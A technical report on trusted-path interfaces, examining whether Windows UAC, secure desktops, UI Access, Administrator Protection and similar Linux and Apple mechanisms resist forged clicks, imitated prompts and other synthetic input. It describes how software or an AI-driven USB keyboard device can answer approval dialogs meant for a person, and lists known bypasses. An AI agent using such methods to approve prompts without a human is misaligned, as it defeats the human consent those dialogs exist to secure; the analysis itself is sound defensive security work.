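# Trusted-path user interfaces: whether operating-system approval dialogs resist automated input

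## What a trusted path is and how a prompt can fail

A trusted path is a channel between a person and the trusted part of a computer system that other software cannot imitate or interfere with. An operating system needs one whenever it asks the user to make a risky decision, such as whether an installer may change system files or an app may use the camera. It usually asks through a dialog box with yes and no buttons. The dialog works as a safeguard only if a person, rather than a program, presses the button.

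When the owner of a Windows computer is also its administrator, Windows still starts the owner's programs with the rights of a standard user, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*. When a program needs administrator rights, Windows shows a dialog where the owner chooses Yes or No. A malicious program may be running in the owner's session and under the owner's account, where programs can normally move the mouse pointer and generate clicks, as test tools and macro utilities do. If the program can click Yes on the dialog it triggered, the dialog offers no protection. Keystrokes, clicks and control activations that come from software rather than from a person at a device are called synthetic input.

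### The Orange Book definition

The classic definition of a trusted path comes from the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), known as the Orange Book, which set graded requirements for computers that handled classified information. Its central concept is the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. The glossary defines a trusted path as a mechanism that lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with the trusted computing base. Only the person or the trusted computing base can activate it, and untrusted software cannot imitate it.

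The scheme first requires a trusted path at class B2, where the requirement covers only login and authentication and only the user may open the channel. Class B3 extends it to other occasions that require a sure connection between the user and the system, such as a change in the user's security level, and allows the trusted computing base to open the channel too. It also requires the path to be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths."

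That step from B2 to B3 matters a good deal for approval dialogs. A user who has just opened the channel has reason to believe that what comes next is genuine. But an approval dialog appears without the user asking for it, usually because a program has attempted something, so the user has to recognize it by its appearance. The "unmistakably distinguishable" standard is hard to meet on a screen where any program can draw a convincing window.

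The Department of Defense also described the adversary. Its glossary defines a Trojan horse as a program with a useful function and additional hidden ones that exploit the legitimate authorizations of the process that invoked it. The malicious program on the owner's computer fits this definition because the owner started it and it has the same rights as the owner's other programs.

### The secure attention key

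A user can open a trusted path by pressing a secure attention key, a key combination that only the operating system can receive, such as Ctrl+Alt+Del in Windows. Pressing it before typing a password brings up the real sign-in screen, because a fake one does not receive the key press and so cannot respond to it.

Larry Osterman, who worked on Windows NT 3.1, explained the choice of Ctrl+Alt+Del in Microsoft's *Why is Control-Alt-Delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)?* (2005). The designers wanted a sequence that no application could intercept, and the security architect, Jim Kelly, looked for one. Ctrl+Alt+Del was the only combination that no shipping application already used, because it rebooted the computer. A reader commented that the security doesn't depend on which keys are chosen. The designers could have reserved the letter E, but that would have broken every program that needed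 it.

Ctrl+Alt+Del is secure because the key press goes to Winlogon, the Windows component that handles sign-in. Winlogon registers the combination as it initializes, before any other application can hook it, according to Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon*. It also creates several separate desktops, including one for the user's programs and one for sign-in and other secure dialogs, and switches to the secure one when the key press arrives. The signed-in user gets full access to the application desktop, while the local system gets full access to all of them, according to Microsoft's *Responsibilities of Winlogon*. An ordinary program therefore isn't notified of the key press and can't access the secure desktop. Tablets without a keyboard use hardware buttons instead. On devices that have both buttons, the combination is Power and Volume down, according to Microsoft's *How does Windows decide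 what instructions to provide for unlocking the PC?* (2022).

The switch to a separate desktop arguably protects the user more than the key does. A reader of the Linux news site LWN, tialaramex (2014), observed in *The status of Wayland security* that the key summons a separate desktop, which captures all input. Another reader, raven667, replied that the approach has merit only to the extent that the operating system commits to it. Windows also accepted the user's password in dialogs that appeared without the key being pressed, and every such dialog inside the user's own desktop weakened the design.

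*Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling* (Morton, 2001) describes the Linux kernel's cruder approach, a key that kills every program that could be masquerading as a login screen, including the running graphical display. Only the superuser may reassign the key. The kernel kills any process that has the console open, so the key also killed harmless services that had left it open by mistake. Poettering listed worse problems when announcing a replacement in version 257 of the system manager systemd. The key could kill the system's first process, which would bring down the whole machine. The design also relied on killed programs staying away from the console, but nothing prevented the same user's processes from opening it again. In the replacement, systemd's login service continuously watches the input devices for Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc, whichever session is in the foreground, then sends a signal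 that the login manager can use to bring back the real login screen.

None of these keys protects a person who doesn't notice that a prompt appeared without requiring one. A commenter on Osterman's post wrote in April 2005 that most people will type a password into anything that looks like a logon prompt, without wondering why they didn't have to press Ctrl+Alt+Del. The post contains no answer to this, and it is hard to see what a technical answer would be.

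### Four failures

The secure attention key protects against fake login screens. Approval dialogs can also fail in other ways, and fixing one failure often doesn't fix another.

- **Forged answer.** Software answers the prompt. A process generates the click or key press that selects Yes, and the operating system records an approval that nobody gave.
- **Imitated prompt.** A program draws a copy of the prompt in order to collect the password that the person types into it.
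- **Steered click.** The person really clicks, but the click lands on a button that the person did not mean to press.
- **Missing prompt.** The protected action goes ahead and no prompt appears.

Most of these failures have been documented on Windows. Microsoft warns in its *User Account Control* policy reference that malicious software can imitate elevation dialogs to obtain passwords. It also describes a steered click, in which software hides the real pointer and displays a false one, so the person presses Allow while aiming at something else. This works because the person assumes that the pointer on the screen shows where the click will land. A filter against synthetic input would not catch it, since the click is genuine. Microsoft counters both attacks by showing the prompt on the secure desktop, a separate desktop from which Windows excludes the user's programs.

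A prompt may be missing by design. Microsoft notes that a child process in Windows inherits its parent's access rights, so an approved program can start other programs without further approval. An administrator can also set the notification slider to "Never notify," which makes Windows approve administrators' elevation requests automatically. Protecting the dialog doesn't help in either case because no dialog appears.

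The rest of this report focuses on forged answers, in which software presses the button itself, and discusses the other three failures where they bear on this one. A careful user can sometimes spot an imitation or hesitate before a click that seems out of place. But the user plays no part in a forged answer, so the operating system has to supply the whole defense.

### Which process is answering

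Whether a forged answer works depends on which of four positions it comes from. These positions recur in every operating system and can be ranked.

1. **An ordinary process in the user's session.** It has the user's rights and nothing more. This is the malicious program of the opening example, and a prompt that fails against it has failed at its basic job.
2. **A process holding an automation grant.** An automation grant is a permission, given once by the user, that lets a program operate other programs' interfaces. Bigham (2026), in *HIDAgent*, observes that software simulating a keyboard and mouse often works through accessibility interfaces, and usually needs special permission on the host computer.
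3. **A process with administrator or root rights.** Such a process already has what an elevation prompt guards, so forging an answer to that prompt would gain it little. Prompts that guard something else, a payment for example, may still be worth forging.
4. **Software outside the system.** A hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), a remote console or a programmable USB keyboard delivers its input from below or from outside, and the operating system receives it as though it came from a person's hands.

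The last position has become cheap to set up. Bigham built a device from three off-the-shelf parts costing less than $30 in total. A microcontroller presents itself to the target computer as a regular keyboard and mouse, a capture adapter reads the target's video output, and an AI model on a second computer decides what to click. The target needs no additional software. When Bigham connected the device, Macs and Windows machines displayed a keyboard configuration window that Bigham could dismiss or ignore. The main technical annoyance was that target devices mishandled commands that arrived faster than a human would send them. Pauses of about a tenth of a second fixed this.

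Software outside a virtual machine can send even the secure attention key to the system inside it. *Add Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc key command for logind's SecureAttentionKey*, a patch by n3rdopolis (2025), adds a menu item to a virtual-machine console so that its operator can send systemd's new combination to the guest system. This has a legitimate use, since someone who administers a virtual machine has no other keyboard to press. But it means that the guarantee that "only the operating system can receive it" applies to programs inside the system and doesn't cover who or what sends the combination.

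A higher place on the ladder does not mean more power in every respect. A USB keyboard is at the top because rules about what processes may do to one another do not apply to it. It can type anything, but it can read a file only by operating the screen as a user would, so in that respect it is much weaker than a root process.

### Consent, credentials and physical presence

Prompts also differ in what an attacker gains from a successful forgery. A consent prompt requires only a click or a key press, while a credential prompt also requires a password, a PIN or a biometric such as a fingerprint. By default, Windows shows consent prompts to administrators and credential prompts to standard users.

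A forged click is enough to approve a consent prompt, but a credential prompt also requires the password. Microsoft points out that a person who selects Yes on an imitated consent prompt gives the malware no elevation, because there is no genuine request behind the button. An imitated credential prompt may capture the password. Microsoft adds that a stolen password does not by itself give malware elevated rights, and that other protections hinder malware from taking control of the interface even when it has the password. The credential prompt therefore still depends on the defense it seemed to replace, because once software has the password, only its inability to type into the genuine dialog keeps it from approving the request.

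A physical presence check does not rely on a secret. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's devices. The confirmation bypasses the operating system and the main processor, and Apple designed it so that software running as root, or even in the kernel, cannot forge it. The user confirms by double-pressing the side button on an iPhone with Face ID, or by scanning a fingerprint on a device with Touch ID. A forged click cannot pass this check, whatever its source. A programmable keyboard cannot pass it either, because its keys do not use that physical link.

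The check establishes that somebody pressed the button, but not what that person believed they were approving, because the instruction to press still comes from the ordinary user interface. Software that controls the interface could misdescribe the request and wait for a real press. Apple uses the mechanism sparingly, to confirm Apple Pay transactions and to finish pairing a Touch ID keyboard with a Mac. A person might tolerate pressing a hardware button for a payment, but it would be a nuisance for every camera permission and software update.

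### The conflict with accessibility

Some people cannot use a mouse or a keyboard. They use speech recognition, a single switch, an eye tracker or an on-screen keyboard, and a program turns what they do into clicks and keystrokes, so all their input is synthetic. An operating system that accepted all synthetic input at its prompts would have no defense against forged answers, but one that rejected all of it would prevent these users from installing software or granting permissions on their own computers.

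The secure attention key was an early example of this problem. Pressing three keys at once is difficult or impossible with some physical impairments, so Windows has a setting that waives the requirement. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* warns that without the key press, users are open to programs that imitate the sign-in dialog and capture their passwords, and Microsoft advises against the waiver.

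Windows also lets some programs simulate Ctrl+Alt+Del. According to Microsoft's *SendSAS function (sas.h)*, a program may do this if it runs as a system service or has UI Access, a flag that lets accessibility software operate the windows of more privileged programs. A program with the flag must be digitally signed and stored in a protected folder. The computer's policy must also permit the simulation. By default, according to *Disable or enable software Secure Attention Sequence*, only accessibility programs already running on the secure desktop may simulate the keys.

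Operating systems usually compromise by refusing synthetic input in general but exempting trusted assistive programs. The strength of the prompt then depends on how hard it is for other software to gain the exemption or take over a program that already has it. AI agents that read the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard are a new kind of program seeking this exemption. The system cannot decide which input to trust just by inspecting it more closely, because a click that relays a disabled user's decision can be identical to one generated by malware.

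## Windows: the User Account Control prompt on the secure desktop

Windows mostly protects its approval prompt by limiting which programs can send input to it, rather than by checking whether a click is genuine. When a program asks for administrator rights, User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista, shows the prompt on the secure desktop, which the user's programs cannot reach. A second rule limits which programs may send input to which windows. Microsoft calls giving a process administrator rights "elevation".

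### From the request to the answer

Every process in Windows has an access token, a record of the user's identity, groups and privileges that Windows checks when the process tries to open a file or change a setting. An administrator gets two tokens at sign-in, a full one and a limited one, according to Microsoft. Windows uses the limited token to start Explorer, the program that displays the desktop, and programs the user starts from there inherit the limited token.

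*Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, by Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, describes how Windows makes the limited token. Windows keeps only five privileges, including those for shutting down the computer and changing the time zone. It leaves the Administrators group in the token but marks it so that it can deny access but not grant it. Removing the group would have let the user's limited programs open some files that the same user's administrator programs could not, namely files whose permissions refuse administrators but admit another group the user belongs to.

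Russinovich and Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* describe what happens when a program needs more than the limited token allows:

1. A program tries to start another one that requires administrator rights, and the attempt fails. Programs usually declare the requirement in a manifest, a short description attached to the program file. For older installers, Windows looks for signs such as "setup" or "install" in the file name.
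2. The Windows function that made the attempt recognizes the error and passes the request to the Application Information service, which runs as part of the system.
3. The service starts a program called Consent.exe, which takes a picture of the screen, fades it and switches to a desktop that only Local System, the account of Windows' own core services, can access. It paints the faded picture as the background and displays the prompt in front of it.
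4. The person answers, and Windows switches back to the user's desktop.
5. After a Yes, the service starts the program with the full token. After a No, the program that made the request gets an "access denied" error.

The dimmed windows behind the prompt are therefore only a picture. Microsoft chose this over the plain background of the sign-in screen because people are usually in the middle of something when the prompt appears, according to *User Account Control Prompts on the Secure Desktop*, a May 2006 post by its UAC team. Earlier test versions of Vista had shown the prompt as an ordinary dialog near the window that caused it.

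### Sessions, window stations and desktops

The secure desktop uses a mechanism that Windows already had for its sign-in screen. Each signed-in user has a session. A session contains window stations, and a window station contains desktops, which hold the windows, as Scorpio Software's *Windows 10 Desktops vs. Sysinternals Desktops* (2019) explains. Only one window station, winsta0, can receive input from the user. The programs that the user starts run on its Default desktop, according to Microsoft's *Window Station and Desktop Creation*, while the sign-in screen and the elevation prompt use the Winlogon desktop. (The virtual desktops that Windows offers for sorting windows are something else, and all of them sit inside Default.)

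Only one desktop is active at a time. The active desktop is the one the user sees, and it receives keyboard and mouse input, according to Microsoft's *Desktops*. The Winlogon desktop's access list admits very few accounts, including Local System. An ordinary program cannot open that desktop, and it cannot switch the screen to another one while the prompt is showing.

A program can try to press a button for the user by sending a message straight to the button's window, but Windows delivers such messages only between processes on the same desktop. The program can also call SendInput, a function that adds keystrokes and clicks to the general input stream. According to Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010), these events enter Windows at the same low level as signals from a real keyboard or mouse. They still don't reach the prompt, because SendInput works only within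 the caller's own session and desktop, according to an answer in *SendInput fails on UAC prompt*, a thread on the programming forum Stack Overflow.

A programmable USB keyboard like the one Bigham built sends its keystrokes to whichever desktop is active, so it can answer a consent prompt on the secure desktop as a person would.

Developers of remote-support software often run into this barrier. Perry (2026), in *proper requirements to test in house before buying an EV*, asked Microsoft's developer forum for help with a home-made tool meant for about 2,800 customers. When a UAC prompt appeared, the tool could no longer capture the screen, and Perry had to click the prompt by hand at the test machine before remote control resumed. One respondent explained that commercial tools often install a system service that can place a helper on the secure desktop.

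Another forum member, RLWA32, tested the prompt on Windows 10 and found that a process running as Local System could activate the Yes button without sending keystrokes. So the dialog does not check that a person is answering, and its protection depends on keeping other accounts off the secure desktop.

### Integrity levels and shatter attacks

Windows has a second barrier because elevated programs don't stay on the secure desktop. Once the user approves an installer, its window opens on the ordinary desktop alongside other programs' windows.

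Before Vista, any process on a user's desktop could control any window there by sending it messages, according to Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. An unprivileged program could therefore operate a privileged program's window and perhaps gain that program's rights, which was known as a shatter attack. Developers usually fixed this by removing the windows from privileged programs. That fix did not work for UAC, because UAC deliberately runs programs with different rights on the same desktop.

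Microsoft's answer was User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI), which stops a process from sending input to the windows of a process with a higher integrity level. Integrity levels are trust labels that Windows attaches to processes. A few programs with deliberately reduced rights, such as Internet Explorer in protected mode, run at the low level. Ordinary programs run at medium, elevated programs at high, and system services at system. Vista also moved services off the user's desktop in case UIPI proved inadequate.

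Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* describes what UIPI blocks. A lower-integrity process can generally read the text of a higher-integrity window but cannot change it. It also cannot attach hooks (code that monitors another program's input) to a higher-integrity process or load its own code into one. If it sends a forbidden message, Windows discards the message, but the sending function still returns success. UIPI also restricts SendInput, and when it blocks a call, the error code doesn't indicate that UIPI was the cause, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*.

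UIPI does not protect what appears on the screen. Any program can paint over a more privileged program's window, because the Windows graphics model does not control which program draws where. Programs at different privilege levels also share the clipboard, although Windows does not allow pasting on the secure desktop. Accessibility programs with UI Access are allowed to send input to more privileged programs.

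### What remains when the prompt moves to the ordinary desktop

If an administrator turns off the switch to the secure desktop, the prompt appears among the user's own programs, but UIPI should still stop them from pressing Yes. Russinovich noted in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that the dialog still runs as Local System, and Windows gives that account's processes the system integrity level. A malicious program in the user's session normally runs at medium integrity, so Windows should discard its clicks.

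Moving the prompt off the secure desktop removes the protection against deception. The 2006 post describes a program that starts its own installer, waits for the genuine prompt, and covers the details with a picture that makes the request look like Windows Update. The user then approves a real request based on false information. UIPI doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict what programs draw on the screen, and it doesn't stop the false-pointer trick either. Russinovich says the separate desktop exists mainly to prevent this kind of drawing. The secure desktop is therefore a second layer of defense against forged answers from ordinary programs, but the main defense against programs that trick the user into clicking.

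Some Windows password dialogs appeared on the ordinary desktop without comparable protection. Dan.Lister reported in *Windows Security Popup (CredentialUIBroker.exe)*, a post on an automation software forum, that a company's automated processes had for years filled in the password window shown when opening a remote application, until the January 2026 Windows update prevented it.

Windows authentication dialogs now accept input only from trusted local sources: a physical keyboard, an accessibility program with UI Access, or a program running with administrator rights. Microsoft made this change intentionally to address a vulnerability, according to its *New behavior restricting certain applications to autofill credentials* (2026). The dialogs may ignore virtual keyboards in screen-sharing tools such as Microsoft Teams. Microsoft suggests running an affected tool as administrator as a temporary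 workaround, but only in tightly controlled environments. Windows therefore filters input to these dialogs by source, but the filter doesn't stop a program that already has administrator rights.

### The settings and their defaults

According to Microsoft, the default setting for administrators in Windows 11 is "Prompt for consent for non-Windows binaries," under which a program that isn't part of Windows triggers a consent prompt on the secure desktop. Standard users get a credential prompt by default, though Microsoft recommends that organizations automatically refuse their requests for administrator rights. A person who needs those rights then has to sign in with an administrator account.

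A separate policy, which Microsoft lists as enabled by default, makes every elevation prompt appear on the secure desktop, regardless of the prompt settings for administrators and standard users.

Most people see only a slider with four positions, of which Microsoft's *User Account Control settings* marks the second as the default.

| Slider position | Prompt when programs install software or change the computer | Prompt when the user changes Windows settings | Where the prompt appears |
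|---|---|---|---|
| Always notify | Yes | Yes | Secure desktop |
| Notify only when apps try to make changes (default) | Yes | No | Secure desktop |
| The same, "do not dim my desktop" | Yes | No | Ordinary desktop |
| Never notify | No | No | Nowhere |

The "do not dim my desktop" option moves the prompt off the secure desktop, although its label suggests only a change in appearance. Microsoft advises against it unless the computer takes a long time to dim the desktop. "Never notify" silently approves administrators' requests and refuses those of standard users. Unlike the bottom position in Windows 7, it does not turn UAC off altogether. To do that, an administrator must now disable a separate policy.

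Windows can also require the user to press Ctrl+Alt+Del before typing a password into an elevation prompt. The option, "Require trusted path for credential entry," is off by default. Russinovich recommended it to security-conscious home users.

### Imitation prompts and the 2012 experiment

That option exists because the secure desktop protects only the genuine prompt. Readers of the 2006 post noticed this within a day, and one asked what would stop a program from taking a screenshot, dimming it, and drawing a fake prompt on top. The UAC team conceded that malware could still imitate the prompt, but replied that doing so would not give it administrator rights.

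That answer works for consent prompts but is weaker for credential prompts. Russinovich warned that malware could wait for a standard user to request elevation, intercept the request, and show a fake prompt to capture an administrator's password. The attacker could then use the password to infect the administrator's account. He therefore strongly discouraged companies from letting standard users elevate programs with an administrator's password.

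Microsoft argues in its current documentation that malware can imitate the secure desktop only if the user has already installed it, and that it cannot be installed silently because UAC would ask for approval. But a program can draw a window without administrator rights. In 2012, researchers showed that even a web page could collect passwords this way.

In *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2012) hired 504 users of Windows Vista, Windows 7 or Mac OS X through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supposedly to review three online games. The first two games were real. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which told visitors that they needed to install software from the maker of their operating system (Silverlight for Windows or QuickTime for the Mac). A few seconds later, the page displayed a fake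 operating-system password window.

The researchers could not ethically collect or test the passwords, so the page recorded only their length. To find out who had been fooled, they later asked participants whether the password was genuine. Anyone who said no was asked for permission to send it in for analysis, which made it seem safer to admit that a genuine password was real.

Of all participants, 95 (18%) admitted typing a real password. The rate was highest for the imitation UAC prompts, at 57 of 192 people (29.7%). It was 17 of 93 (18.3%) for an imitation of another Windows password window, which does not normally dim the screen, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two Mac imitations got passwords from 4 of 92 and 8 of 101 people. The researchers cautioned against concluding that Mac users were less vulnerable, because they had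 put more effort into the Windows imitations. When they repeated one of the UAC versions that July, 41 of 199 people (21%) entered a real password, compared with 27% the first time.

Many of the participants who did not enter their passwords had not realized that the window was trying to steal them. Of 356 people asked why they had not entered one, 173 said they thought the window was trying to steal it, and 209 said they were worried that the software might harm their computer or steal information. Some noticed that the fake window asked for more than a real one would. One participant remembered that installing Silverlight had not required a password before, which is what an administrator would expect, because the default consent prompt does not ask for one.

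These figures are dated, since they describe Windows Vista and 7, and they rely on what participants admitted. The fake prompts were also cruder than those a program on the computer could produce. They appeared inside the browser window with the user name left blank, and the researchers didn't dim the rest of the screen because dimming only the web page would have looked suspicious. Malware on the computer could dim the whole screen. On the other hand, some participants may have trusted the sites because a university had sent them there.

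Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that an operating system with a trusted path for passwords must also stop asking for the same passwords in windows that are easy to imitate. Otherwise, users will get into the habit of typing them anywhere.

### Automatic elevation

In Vista, Windows itself triggered many of the prompts, and users complained. Russinovich argued that the extra prompts only made people click through a dialog that the vast majority didn't read. Windows 7 therefore let many Windows programs elevate without a prompt, and the default setting in Windows 11 still exempts Windows' own programs.

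Russinovich describes the rules for automatic elevation in Windows 7. The program must carry the digital signature reserved for code that ships with Windows, so other Microsoft software does not qualify. It must also be in a directory that standard users cannot modify. An ordinary program file must also request automatic elevation in its manifest, unless it is on a short built-in list. Microsoft left out the command prompt because it can run any script. Microsoft also refused users' requests to add their own programs to the list, because it feared that developers would have their installers add programs instead of rewriting those programs to work without administrator rights.

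The rules check which program is making the request, and they rely on a Windows program doing only what Microsoft wrote it to do. They cannot ensure this within a single integrity level. Explorer runs at medium integrity, like the user's other programs, and the integrity rules do not stop one medium program from interfering with another. Russinovich accepted that malware could gain administrator rights by exploiting a trusted Windows program. He defended the new default as "no more or less secure" than "Always notify" because malware could also exploit elevations that did show a prompt.

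This defense of automatic elevation depends on the prompt not being much of an obstacle. It also leaves out that a silent elevation gives the user no chance to refuse. The US military's configuration rules for Windows 11 are stricter than the default. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Windows 11 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) requires a consent prompt on the secure desktop for administrators, without the default's exemption for Windows programs.

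### Why Microsoft did not call it a security boundary

A security boundary is a separation that the vendor promises to protect by treating any breach as a vulnerability and fixing it. Vista's designers originally wanted UAC to be a security boundary. According to Russinovich, they dropped that goal for usability and compatibility with existing software.

The prompt names the program file that will receive administrator rights but not the other code the file will load or the data it will open. If the file has no digital signature, the prompt shows little more than a file name, and malware may have replaced the file. An elevated program also shares settings with the user's ordinary programs, because people expect their preferences and extensions to work in both, so malware can influence the elevated program by changing those settings. A user can therefore read a genuine prompt carefully, approve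 the program they intended, and still give administrator rights to malware, which neither the secure desktop nor UIPI can prevent.

Russinovich admitted that the consent prompt "looks and smells like a security feature," but said its main purpose was convenience. If people had to change accounts for every administrative task, he argued, most would switch to the administrator account and stay there, and developers would keep writing programs that assumed administrator rights. People who wanted a real security boundary could use a standard account for daily work and switch to a separate administrator account when necessary.

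The design may still seem odd, since Microsoft built a separate desktop and a system of trust labels around a prompt that it would not promise to defend. A way around UAC therefore did not automatically count as a vulnerability. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows commit the company to fixing flaws in security features that have no built-in limitation preventing them from doing their job, and Russinovich had described several such limitations in UAC. Microsoft has since changed its position with Administrator Protection, a newer form of elevation that it designed to provide "a strong security boundary" with no silent elevations.

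## Windows: the exemption for accessibility software and Administrator Protection

The rule that stops ordinary programs from operating more privileged windows also interferes with screen readers and on-screen keyboards, so Windows exempts them with the UI Access flag. UAC was not a security boundary, so Microsoft had little reason to treat weaknesses in this exemption as urgent until it introduced Administrator Protection, a stricter replacement for UAC. An outside reviewer found five ways to use the exemption to get administrator rights without anyone approving a prompt.

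### Why accessibility software needs an exemption

Assistive programs have to read and operate other programs for their users, including more privileged ones, according to Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies*. For example, suppose a person who types with an on-screen keyboard approves an installer, which then runs at high integrity. The keyboard, started with the person's ordinary rights, would run at medium integrity. User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) would discard the keyboard's input to the installer, so the person could approve the installation but not click through it.

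Windows Vista solved this with the UI Access flag in a process's access token. James Forshaw of Google Project Zero explains that Windows checks for the flag when the process first connects to the window system and, if it is set, lifts many of the UIPI restrictions. A limited user's program cannot set the flag on itself, so the Application Information service, which also handles elevation, sets it and starts the program.

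The service does this without showing a prompt, with good reason, because people might otherwise need their accessibility program to approve starting it. But this means nobody approves the extra power when a program receives it, so the protection depends on the checks that determine which programs qualify.

### Which programs qualify

The service checks three things:

- **Manifest.** The program must request UI Access in its manifest.
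- **Signature.** The program must carry a digital signature from a certificate that the computer trusts. Any such certificate will do, and Microsoft does not have to approve the program.
- **Location.** The program must be in a folder where only administrators can write, such as Program Files or the Windows folder. The service excludes some subfolders of the Windows folder because ordinary users can write to them.

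An administrator can turn off the location requirement with a separate policy, which Microsoft says is mainly useful in certain remote assistance scenarios.

None of these checks establishes that the program helps a disabled person. Microsoft tells developers to use UI Access only in accessibility software, and not to use it just to keep a window on top of everything else, but the service cannot enforce this. The signature identifies the publisher, and the location suggests that an administrator agreed to the installation. UI Access is therefore a kind of automation grant that can come with an installer, and the person who approved the installer may not know that it included the grant.

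### What the flag permits

According to Microsoft, a program with UI Access can bring any window to the front, send keystrokes and clicks to any application's window, and monitor keyboard input at every integrity level. It can also stay on top of all other windows. UI Access does not let it load its own code into a process with a higher integrity level.

The service usually raises the program's integrity level too, which makes that limit less important than it seems. When an administrator's limited session starts a UI Access program, the service gives it high integrity, the same level as elevated programs. When a standard user starts one, the service raises its level only 16 steps above that of the user's other programs. Medium and high integrity are 4,096 steps apart.

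The higher level protects the accessibility program from the user's other programs, which could otherwise insert code into it and use its UI Access flag. But it also puts the program on the same level as every elevated program on the desktop. UIPI does not separate processes at the same level, so the accessibility program can load code into any elevated process that has a window, even if the window is invisible, and Forshaw notes that the flag is then irrelevant.

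A program that has the UI Access flag but not the higher level can do less. It needs an elevated window that does something useful when operated, such as an administrator's command prompt, which runs whatever is typed into it. Microsoft says that a standard user's UI Access programs cannot operate elevated windows at all. Forshaw disagrees, and Microsoft's own list of what UI Access programs can do supports him, since it includes sending input to any application's window.

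UI Access does not let a program control the elevation prompt, which runs at the system integrity level. Microsoft says an assistive program can operate windows at that level only if it runs on the secure desktop under the system account, where the UI Access flag has no effect. An on-screen keyboard running on the user's desktop therefore cannot answer the prompt.

### Prompts during remote assistance

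One policy lets UI Access programs move the prompt to the ordinary desktop. It exists because the secure desktop interferes with remote support.

In a Windows Remote Assistance session, a helper sees and controls someone else's desktop over a network. If a standard user's program needs administrator rights, Windows shows the prompt on the secure desktop and pauses the helper's session. The helper then cannot see the prompt to enter an administrator password, even if only the helper has one.

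According to Microsoft, enabling the policy lets Remote Assistance and other UI Access programs turn off the secure desktop for these prompts. The prompt then appears on the user's desktop and in the helper's view of it, so the helper can enter the password. The policy is off by default. Microsoft says it affects only standard users' prompts, not administrators', on both Windows 11 and earlier versions.

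Microsoft warns that a malicious program could intercept data passing between the prompt and the application, and recommends keeping the policy disabled. That data could include an administrator's password, since the prompts are usually for credentials. Stigaview's *WN22 SO 000390*, a US Defense Department security rule for Windows Server 2022, requires administrators to keep the policy disabled.

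When setting up the session, the user can also prevent the pause by ticking a box that allows the helper to respond to UAC prompts. But ticking it triggers an elevation prompt on the secure desktop, which a standard user lacks the password to answer. The option therefore does not work for the users most likely to need an administrator's help.

### How Administrator Protection works

Under UAC, elevated programs share files and settings with the user's ordinary programs. Administrator Protection prevents this by running elevated programs under a separate account.

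spoofy's *Evolving the Windows User Model* (2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes the design. If a user named BobFoo needs administrator rights, Windows creates a hidden account called admin_BobFoo with separate files and settings. The account has no password, and only certain system processes can sign in to it. In a preview build that Chester (2025), in *Administrator Protection Review*, examined, the list of permitted programs contained only Consent.exe, which displays the elevation prompt.

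When the user approves a request, Windows creates a token for the hidden account and gives it to the program that needs it. Windows destroys the token when the program ends, and the next administrative task needs a new approval, according to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026). The user approves each request through Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system that accepts a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The 2025 post also mentions a simpler setting that requires only confirmation.

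Administrator Protection also removes automatic elevation. The change affected 23 programs and about 92 software components that other programs could call. The one exception is that Windows still silently elevates programs listed in certain startup settings, which only an administrator can edit. Microsoft tested 79 known ways around UAC and found that Administrator Protection fully or partly blocked all but one.

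The separate account also puts elevated programs behind a barrier that Microsoft already defends. Microsoft's list of Windows security boundaries includes the separation between user accounts but not UAC.

The two accounts still share a desktop, where integrity levels determine which program can control which. Google Project Zero describes Administrator Protection as a third form of UAC because it uses the same infrastructure and code with some changes. Administrator Protection also inherited UI Access from UAC.

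### The Project Zero review

Microsoft asked Forshaw, who had a long record of finding ways around UAC, to help find flaws in Administrator Protection while it was still in preview. Microsoft provided a design document and promised to fix any flaws before release or in a security update.

The document did not make clear what Microsoft considered the boundary, so Forshaw assumed that an attack had to do at least one of three things: tamper with the hidden account's files or settings, take over a program running under that account, or start a program with administrator rights without showing a prompt. An attack that caused a prompt to appear did not count, even though the prompt might not accurately describe what the program was about to do.

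Forshaw found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently. Some were old UAC flaws with public test cases, and others were mistakes in the new feature. One came from five Windows behaviors that were harmless until Administrator Protection combined them. The new design created a fresh sign-in session for every elevation, but older parts of Windows had been safe only because an elevated program normally used its session before a limited program could interfere with it. Microsoft fixed this flaw before the first release.

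Five of the nine came from UI Access, which Forshaw says the design document had not considered enough. Microsoft had carried the mechanism over unchanged. An accessibility program still ran under the limited user's account but at high integrity, and it still started without a prompt. An attacker's code running inside one could take over an elevated program on the same desktop, even though that program belonged to the hidden account. The attacker did not have to wait for the user to approve anything, because Windows runs some maintenance tasks with administrator rights and without a prompt.

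In these attacks, no consent prompt appeared, so software never pressed Yes. The 2025 post had already pointed out that UI Access alone would not let an attacker operate the prompt, and nothing in Forshaw's findings contradicts that. Microsoft had protected the prompt well, but the exemption for accessibility software gave attackers another way to get the same administrator rights.

### What went wrong with UI Access, and the repair

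Some of the flaws were in the checks on what counts as accessibility software. The location check relied on only administrators being able to put files in the folders it accepted, but Windows could install signed app packages in one of those folders without administrator rights. Microsoft added that folder to the list of exclusions. Another flaw was that the service checked a program's actual location but then started it using the path supplied by the caller, which could lead somewhere else by then.

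Microsoft had also tried to prevent programs from copying the flag. If a program lowered the integrity level of a UI Access token, Windows was supposed to remove the flag. Forshaw found that some parts of the Windows kernel lowered the level without removing the flag.

The shared profile was a more basic problem. Administrator Protection protected elevated programs by giving them their own settings, but the accessibility programs that could control elevated programs still read the limited user's settings. Any of that user's programs could change those settings, some of which determined where an accessibility program looked for its code.

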